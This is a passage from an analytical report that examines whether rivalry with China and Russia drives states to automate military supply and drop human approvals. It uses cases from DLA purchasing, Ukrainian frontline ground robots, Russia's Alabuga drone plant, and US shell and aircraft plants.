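Most of this automation came before DLA officials cited rivalry with China and Russia as a reason for it. By 2016, software was already choosing suppliers for about a third of small purchases. DLA said its bots were meant to eliminate repetitive manual tasks, and the manager of the early bots turned down ideas that would save only 20 hours a year because the return was too low. According to Nextgov, Roberts called the pandemic a turning point in the agency's use of new technology. When he mentioned China and Russia in November 2025, DLA was placing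 about 10,000 automated orders a day, and its workload had barely changed since fiscal year 2021, when it issued about 10,000 contract actions a day.

Competition with other states may have been an unstated reason for automation. The Pentagon had already made it the main concern of its 2018 defense strategy when DLA developed its first unattended bots that year. But the purchasing program's rules suggest that cost mattered more than speed. The program accepts 170 days of delay to save $10, which an agency racing to supply a war would be unlikely to allow.

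This weakens the race argument as an explanation of how people lost their part in routine purchasing, since the desire to save money seems to have been enough. But if states drop human checks to save money, an agreement with China to slow down would not bring those checks back.

In the known cases so far, wartime software has advised people, who still made the decisions. The planners of 1991 and the officers of 2026 both got new software within weeks because they needed to move forces quickly. Neither Iraq nor Iran could have won by automating its supply first, so these wars don't test the race argument's central claim.

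The purchases DLA still reserves for people would be a better test. If the agency let its program award contracts for parts that need first-article tests, and did so because China had automated such purchases, that would be the first clear case of rivalry removing a human approval in this record.

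## What states at war have done with transport and factories

States at war have the strongest reason to speed up their supply, so their conduct comes closest to testing the race argument. If the argument is right, they should be removing people from supply work to outpace the enemy, and dropping human checks in particular. But a state at war may also automate because the work kills the people who do it, or because it can't find enough people. An outside observer could easily mistake either motive for a race for speed.

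States will remove people from different jobs depending on why they automate. A state worried about danger to people will remove them from places the enemy can hit and from jobs handling explosives, and leave them in place elsewhere. A state short of workers will automate wherever machines cost less than the wages it would have to offer. Only a state racing for speed has much reason to drop an approval that takes an official ten minutes in a safe office.

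### Supply robots at the Ukrainian front

Ukraine uses small unmanned ground vehicles to carry ammunition, food and water to its front line and to bring back the wounded. They carry 200 to 300 kilograms, according to Censor.NET's *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026). The table shows how quickly their use has grown. Its 2026 counts are defense ministry figures reported in 24 Kanal's *Українські військові встановили рекорд із застосування НРК* (2026), and its 2025 count is from Kabachynskyi's *Ukraine’s Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month* (2026).

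| Month | Missions by ground robots |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2,931 |
| January 2026 | 7,511 |
| April 2026 | 11,028 |
| July 2026 | 19,935 |
| October 2026 | 31,398 |

The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports that the vast majority of the missions are simple supply runs. Units earn points for each successful mission and can spend them on equipment, so they have a reason to log every run and perhaps to split one load into two. That might inflate the totals somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain a nearly elevenfold rise in 11 months.

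There is no reliable national figure for the robots' share of frontline supply. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reported that a Ukrainian colonel put it at 70% for one brigade. The government's goal is 100%, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants robots doing 100% of frontline logistics* (2026). Both figures cover only the last stretch of the journey, to positions at the front, and not the depots and roads behind it.

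Danger explains the use of robots much better than speed does. According to another Lowy Institute article, the "kill zone" that enemy drones watch and attack has grown from a few kilometers to as much as 15 to 20. Units lost so many vehicles on supply and evacuation runs that they ran short of pickup trucks. The defense ministry also says that the robots replace people in the most dangerous areas.

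Officials would naturally prefer to say they use robots to save lives, but the robots' slowness supports that explanation. One unit's robot made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours driving, or about five hours a trip. At 250 kilograms a load, it would take about 20 hours of driving to deliver a metric ton. A pickup at 30 kilometers an hour could cross even the widest kill zone in 40 minutes. An army that cared only about speed would keep using pickups unless they seldom arrived.

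Ukraine removed drivers because Russian drones were killing them, and it would have had the same reason to do so if Russia had automated none of its own supply transport. Rivalry therefore drove this change, but through a different mechanism from the one in the race argument.

The change also came fast. The Insider, an independent Russian outlet, reports that the number of Ukrainian units using ground robots rose from 67 in November 2025 to 167 by March 2026. Missions per unit rose only from about 44 to 54 over the same months, so most of the growth in missions came from new users. Horowitz's theory that reorganization slows military innovation would predict slower adoption. Ukraine may have avoided some of the delay by adding robot companies to its brigades instead of rebuilding the brigades around robots. Heavy losses are also a powerful argument against keeping the old way.

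Estimates of the lives saved are less solid than the mission counts. The Modern War Institute, at the US military academy at West Point, wrote that Ukraine's General Staff reports up to 30% fewer casualties because of robots. War on the Rocks, an American military affairs site, attributes what looks like the same number to a 2024 model of what systematic use of robots could achieve. If it is the same number, it is a forecast and doesn't measure the effect of the 31,000 missions a month in 2026.

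### The people behind the robots

The robots have shifted people into other jobs more than they have eliminated the need for them. People have to load, guide and repair each robot, and the defense ministry says it still needs trained operators. Published mission counts don't include crew sizes, but trip times allow a rough minimum estimate. If a typical mission takes five hours, October's missions took about 157,000 hours of driving. With one operator for each moving robot and 200 working hours a month per operator, that is full-time work for about 785 people, not counting mechanics and loaders.

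Delivery by robot may take more labor than delivery by truck. Suppose a truck with two soldiers needs two hours to deliver a ton, which is four hours of human work, while an operator needs about 20 hours to send the same load by robot. But when a driver is killed, the army loses all the work he would have done later. At 2,000 hours a year, and counting only one year of each driver's work, robots save labor if trucks would lose more than one driver for every 125 tons delivered. Danger and labor shortage are therefore hard to separate at the front, since heavy losses make both worse.

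Robots don't last long either. Operators in one company of the Azov brigade told the Odessa Journal that they lose more than ten a month to Russian drones, though we can't calculate a loss rate per trip without knowing how many trips the robots made. By the middle of 2026, the ministry had contracted more than 22,000 robots for the year, and units had completed 66,300 missions, or about three for each robot ordered. Many of those robots had presumably not arrived yet and others were still running, so the typical robot probably completes more trips than that before it is lost. Still, an army that keeps losing robots needs factories and mechanics to replace them, which moves some of the work from the front to the rear.

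Russia also uses ground robots, and Ukraine's defense ministry claims to have hit 4,073 of them between January and November 23, 2026, according to Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026). The ministry says that these losses force Russian units to go back to using armored vehicles and soldiers for some of their supply. This is one side's assessment of its enemy, but it is plausible, and it means that an enemy can force an army to reverse automation as well as to adopt it. A unit that no longer had drivers would have trouble getting supplies if it lost its robots.

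The armies might next remove the operators. Fraza notes that a robot's usefulness depends on secure radio links, autonomy and the ability to work under jamming. If jamming cuts the link often enough, both armies will want robots that can finish a trip alone. An operator who can't reach the robot can't turn it back, as in Waller's proposal for forklifts. The mission counts don't distinguish robots that people steer from robots that steer themselves, so they could keep rising without showing this change.

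Ukraine's points system is more relevant to human approval than the robots are. Units spend their points on drones, jammers and more robots through an online store called Brave1 Market, and by mid-2026 they had ordered nearly 1.9 billion hryvnias' worth of ground robots there. In most armies, a supply officer decides which brigade gets scarce equipment. Ukraine uses a formula for part of that decision and lets units choose what to buy. People still design the formula, and specialists check video of the strikes that units claim on Russian robots, but nobody has to compare brigades' needs before an order goes through.

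Allocating equipment by points is quicker and rewards units that use their equipment well. It also gives the most to units that already have robots, because they can run the missions that earn more points. A brigade that lost its robots would earn fewer points just when it needed replacements. The ministry also buys robots centrally, so officials can presumably correct for this. Even so, this wartime supply system has replaced some case-by-case human judgment with a scoring rule, which doesn't require AI.

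### Workers at the Alabuga drone plant

Russia has responded to its need for attack drones largely by recruiting more workers. The Alabuga plant in Tatarstan, east of Moscow, opened in 2023 with Iranian help and builds the Geran-2, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed drone. By mid-2025 it was making 2,700 Gerans a month and about as many of a second type, the Gerbera, according to Ukrainian intelligence figures in Long War Journal's *Russian Shahed drone maker recruiting for new unmanned systems brigade* (2026). The article attributes this growth partly to labor from Alabuga Polytech, a vocational college that supplies the plant with teenagers and young foreign women.

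Students in the college's promotional videos say they can earn 150,000 rubles a month in their second year and 350,000 in their third, compared with a regional median of 87,000, according to The Insider's *Alabuga Polytech in Russia’s Tatarstan launches social media campaign to recruit minors*. The Insider confirmed that at least some of the teenagers in the videos study there. The pay figures come from advertising, so they may be the best cases, but an employer that advertises four times the median wage to third-year students is having trouble finding workers.

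Foreign recruits seem to get much worse terms. *Від Бразилії до Уганди*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, relays accounts from Radio Liberty and a Washington think tank of recruitment in at least seven African countries, and then in Latin America and Central Asia. Women in the program said up to 90% of recruits went to drone assembly. Many received barely a sixth of the promised $500 a month after deductions, and managers began to confiscate the passports of women who tried to leave. UNIAN also cites earlier reports of a plan to bring in thousands of North Koreans to work shifts of at least 12 hours for about $2.50 an hour. The number of recruits may be smaller than the reach of the advertising suggests. Alabuga itself says 150 women from Central Asia have joined since 2023, according to Radio Azattyk's *«15 квот для Таласской области»*.

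The Alabuga plant is evidence against a simple prediction that military pressure replaces people with machines. Russia had to raise output quickly and sought workers on three continents. The reason may be price more than strategy, since a coerced worker on $80 a month costs less than almost any robot. Western sanctions, which have covered Alabuga since 2024, may also have made good machine tools harder to buy. Russia could be adding machines as well, but without a reliable count of the workforce, outsiders cannot tell whether each worker now produces more drones.

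*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a state that needs its people has to keep some of their goodwill. At Alabuga, the Russian students' wages fit that claim, but the foreign women's treatment doesn't. A worker has leverage if she can quit, and a manager who holds her passport takes most of that leverage away. So a plant's dependence on workers is a weaker safeguard than it seems when they can't quit.

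People do some of the checking at Alabuga too. A second-year student in the videos says he inspects incoming parts, though the videos don't show whether a teenager in that position could reject a shipment when the plant was behind on its quota.

A factory under attack can move underground with its workers still inside, but an army can't cover a 20-kilometer supply route, so it takes the driver out of the truck. Ukrainian drones attacked Alabuga in April 2024 and June 2025. By September 2026 the plant was building underground production halls that already covered about 42,000 square meters, according to an analysis of satellite images in The Moscow Times' *В «Алабуге» строят подземные цеха для производства дронов* (2026).

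### The automated shell line at Mesquite

The United States tried to make more artillery shells by automating production. In November 2022 the Army began paying General Dynamics to set up three highly automated lines in Mesquite, Texas, to forge metal bodies for 155-millimeter shells. The plant opened in May 2024 and was supposed to make 30,000 a month. By August 2026 it had cost $533 million without producing one usable shell, according to ProPublica's *Fiasco in the Factory* (2026).

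ProPublica interviewed 36 current and former employees of the company and the government. Workers described robot arms that caught fire while moving steel heated to 1,800 degrees, dropped the steel on the floor and smashed into nearby machines. Automated carts got lost. So few shells passed inspection that many workers had nothing to do, and managers restricted their use of phones, then banned crossword books and took away chairs. General Dynamics says the article mischaracterizes what happened, but it didn't specify any errors. The Army doesn't dispute that the plant has failed to make the parts.

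The burning robots at Mesquite are weak evidence that robots can't make shells, because experienced workers without robots would probably have failed with the same machines. The supplier, a Turkish firm called Repkon, had designed its line for an older shell, the M107, which uses different steel from the M795 that the Army wanted. Repkon's forming machine often cracked the steel, and its presses misshaped nearly every shell. Mesquite is better evidence about what happens when officials buy a production line in a hurry.

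The Pentagon's inspector general reached a similar view of the purchase. Altman's *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (2026) quotes passages in which Army officials call the plant a "high-risk, high-reward opportunity." They accepted an unproven process because the equipment was available and they expected to get it working sooner than new M795 machines. In December 2022 Congress had granted waivers of competition requirements and other safeguards for contracts related to Ukraine, and the Army made full use of them.

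This is the clearest case here of a government dropping human checks to save time in a war, and the result was a delay. General Dynamics now expects to start production in 2027, about five years after the first contract, at 20,000 shells a month instead of 30,000. If the Army had first required a finished M795 shell made with Repkon's process, and that had taken six months, the delay would have been small compared with the years lost since. The Army says it couldn't do formal testing until it had installed all the machinery, so a review might have missed some of the faults. But officials knew from the start that the line was meant for another shell.

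In terms of the earlier game, the Army bore most of the harm from its own mistake, which should have made it careful. It went ahead because it underestimated the risk. The remaining checks, inspectors on the line and the first-article test, kept bad shells from reaching any gun crew.

The Mesquite case gives less support to the argument that people stay because someone must be answerable. Many named officials and executives approved Mesquite, but as of August 2026 the government had not publicly held General Dynamics or Repkon to account. The responsible General Dynamics unit has won $2.5 billion in other Army awards since the Army stopped work on two of the lines in August 2025. The Army says it will recover money through discounts on later orders. A state can keep people in charge so that it knows whom to punish, then find that punishing them is too slow or awkward. One former Army official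 told ProPublica that terminating the contract for default would have meant years in court.

The automated line also created a security problem, because its foreign supplier, Repkon, had more control over parts of the American shell plant than the workers there. Repkon refused to share the passwords for important equipment, and workers sometimes saw a machine move and realized that someone in Turkey was controlling it. According to two former workers, employees tore out hardware to cut off the remote access. The Army says it has no evidence of spying or sabotage.

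General Dynamics raised its staffing plans for its artillery plant in Mesquite before production began. In *General Dynamics Selects Mesquite Industrial Park for New Artillery Casings Plant*, Dallas Innovates reported an early proposal for about 50 salaried and 75 to 100 hourly jobs to make 20,000 shell casings a month. At the opening, the company promised 400 jobs, as Scaia reported in *Artillery plant in Mesquite "marks a critical expansion" of national defense*. That raised the number of jobs per 1,000 shells of planned monthly output from about seven to 13. The company later furloughed or laid off most of the workers because the plant's automation failed. Job counts alone would not distinguish these losses from those caused by successful automation.

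General Dynamics is now replacing most of Repkon's equipment with traditional machines like those in its century-old plant in Scranton, Pennsylvania. It has also brought in a young company, Deterrence, which promises "autonomous manufacturing systems that learn, adapt, and scale in real time." Meanwhile, the Army has increased total output by expanding and modernizing other plants with less ambitious automation. Output rose from 14,000 shells a month to 36,000 by March 2026, according to the inspector general, though Breaking Defense (2026) reported that an Army official gave Congress a figure of 56,000 in February.

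### Filling shells with fewer people

The best American case for the race argument is another plant run by the same company, General Dynamics, in Camden, Arkansas. The plant fills shells with explosive, assembles them and packs them. Construction began in April 2023 and the plant opened two years later. In *New production facility opens to streamline Army artillery production*, Urbaniak (2025) quotes an Army contracting officer who toured the plant and said that machines drove every process, "with very few operators." A colleague told her that government staff had pressed the company to produce quickly and that the company had responded with automation.

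Camden is supposed to fill 50,000 shells a month. According to Defense and Munitions, the governor of Arkansas put the number of new jobs at 185, or about four for every 1,000 shells a month. That's less than a third of the planned ratio for Mesquite, though filling shells is different work from forging them. The praise comes from officials who managed the contract, and in 2026 the Army was still short of its goal for filling shells, so the planned rate doesn't yet show what the plant produces. Speed did matter here, but the people Camden does without are operators. Government staff still reviewed the documents and visited the site, and nothing in the Army's account suggests that software accepts the finished shells on its own.

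Safety would be a reason to keep people away from this work even in a country with no enemies. In October 2025 an explosion at Accurate Energetic Systems, an explosives maker in Tennessee, killed 16 people. Reducing the number of workers inside a building that holds explosives from 16 to two would cut expected deaths by seven-eighths, even if an explosion remained just as likely. Staff can still control the line from another building, so the plant can protect them without removing any human approvals. At Mesquite's opening, Christine Wormuth, then secretary of the Army, also said that automation would improve workers' safety, but the reports of smoke and failing safety gates there suggest that automation alone doesn't do so.

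### Hand assembly at Arsenal-1

Anduril, an American defense company known for autonomous weapons, began by building aircraft by hand at its Arsenal-1 plant in Ohio. The first product is the Fury, an unmanned jet that flies alongside crewed fighters. Workers assemble it at 22 stations, and the company expects to partly automate tasks such as painting and moving materials later, according to Axios' *Massive Anduril weapons plant preps for production* (2026).

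Anduril's Arsenal-1 plant in Pickaway County, Ohio, is hiring faster than planned. The company expected about 250 employees by the end of 2026 and had passed 300 by October 19, according to J News Network's *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees* (2026). It has committed to 4,008 jobs by 2035. The first Fury autonomous aircraft left the production line on July 27, 2026, and the line can build up to 150 a year, according to Plant Services' *Anduril Industries opens Fury autonomous aircraft manufacturing facility in Ohio*.

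Anduril's main idea is to make its products easy to build. Stone (2026) reported in *High-speed combat drone production starts at new US Anduril plant in days* that the company uses aluminum instead of titanium, borrows methods from makers of recreational boats, and chose a business-jet engine that already had suppliers and mechanics. Anduril had earlier promised to focus on factory automation and on designs that need little hand tooling, according to FlightGlobal. A part that is simple for a new employee to fit is usually simpler for a robot too, so hand assembly may be only an early stage.

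Volume explains much of the difference between Anduril's aircraft plant and the shell plants. Suppose a robot costs $3 million. To pay for itself within a year, it has to save $20,000 on each of 150 aircraft, or about $8 on each of 360,000 shells. A robot also needs a stable design, and engineers may still be changing a new aircraft every month. American Machinist's *Anduril’s Multi-Billion-Dollar Brownfield Plan to Boost Sub Program* (2026) describes a $3.7 billion project in which Anduril plans "highly automated" production of components for Navy submarines. Anduril faces the same foreign rivals in both cases, so rivalry can't explain why it automates one plant more than the other.

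Ohio is also paying for the jobs. WVXU's *Anduril Industries shows off first Ohio-built autonomous drone* (2026) reports that Anduril secured $310 million in grants and could receive more than $450 million from a job-creation tax credit. Together, that is about $190,000 for each of the 4,008 jobs. Anduril would presumably lose part of this money if it filled the plant with robots and hired only a few hundred people. The depot laws protect government workers by limiting what agencies can do, whereas Ohio is subsidizing jobs in a private factory. But the subsidy does not give anyone at the plant the authority to stop a shipment.

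### Danger, labor shortage and speed

The table sets out the main reason for each choice, as far as the evidence allows.

| Case | Main reason | Step automated | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian frontline supply | Danger to drivers | Carrying loads through the kill zone | Load, guide and repair the robots |
| Alabuga, Russia | Higher output with cheap labor | Little that outsiders can confirm | Assemble drones and inspect parts |
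| Mesquite, Texas | Speed | Moving and shaping hot steel | Inspect shells, and now replace the machines |
| Camden, Arkansas | Speed, and probably safety | Filling, assembling and packing shells | Operate the line in small numbers |
| Arsenal-1, Ohio | Higher output at low cost | Little so far | Assemble aircraft by hand |

Speed was a motive in both American shell plants, which supports the race argument's claim that governments want speed in a war. But in none of the five cases did a state let software take over an approval because a rival had done so. The closest case is Mesquite, where the Army dropped checks but people still made every decision, with less review than usual. Transcom's officers got new software within weeks of the start of the war with Iran, but they still made the decisions in the examples they have described. Missiles were replaced slowly in that war more because orders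 were uncertain than because of inspectors.

China is not in the table because it hasn't fought a major war since 1979 and so has no comparable record. This is a serious gap because China is the rival American officials name most often. Footage of an unmanned supply vehicle on Chinese state television would be the government's own claim about its equipment. It could show that the vehicle exists, but not how often the army uses it or whether someone off camera is steering it.

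Five cases from three countries can't settle the question, and they aren't a random sample. Ukraine publishes its mission counts partly to advertise its success, while much of what outsiders know about Alabuga comes from its enemies or its recruiters. Secrecy also hides some kinds of automation more than others. Anyone with a drone can film a robot hauling ammunition, but an army could let software decide which brigade gets the ammunition without any outsider noticing. Reports like these are therefore least likely to cover the decisions that matter most for the race argument. The technology is also moving quickly, and Ukraine now completes about as many missions in three days as it did in all of November 2025.

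A ceasefire in Ukraine would help show whether the army uses supply robots mainly because of the danger to drivers. If so, units should return to trucks once the drone attacks stop, because trucks are faster and need less labor per ton. If units keep using the robots on safe roads, the army has probably found another reason to prefer them.
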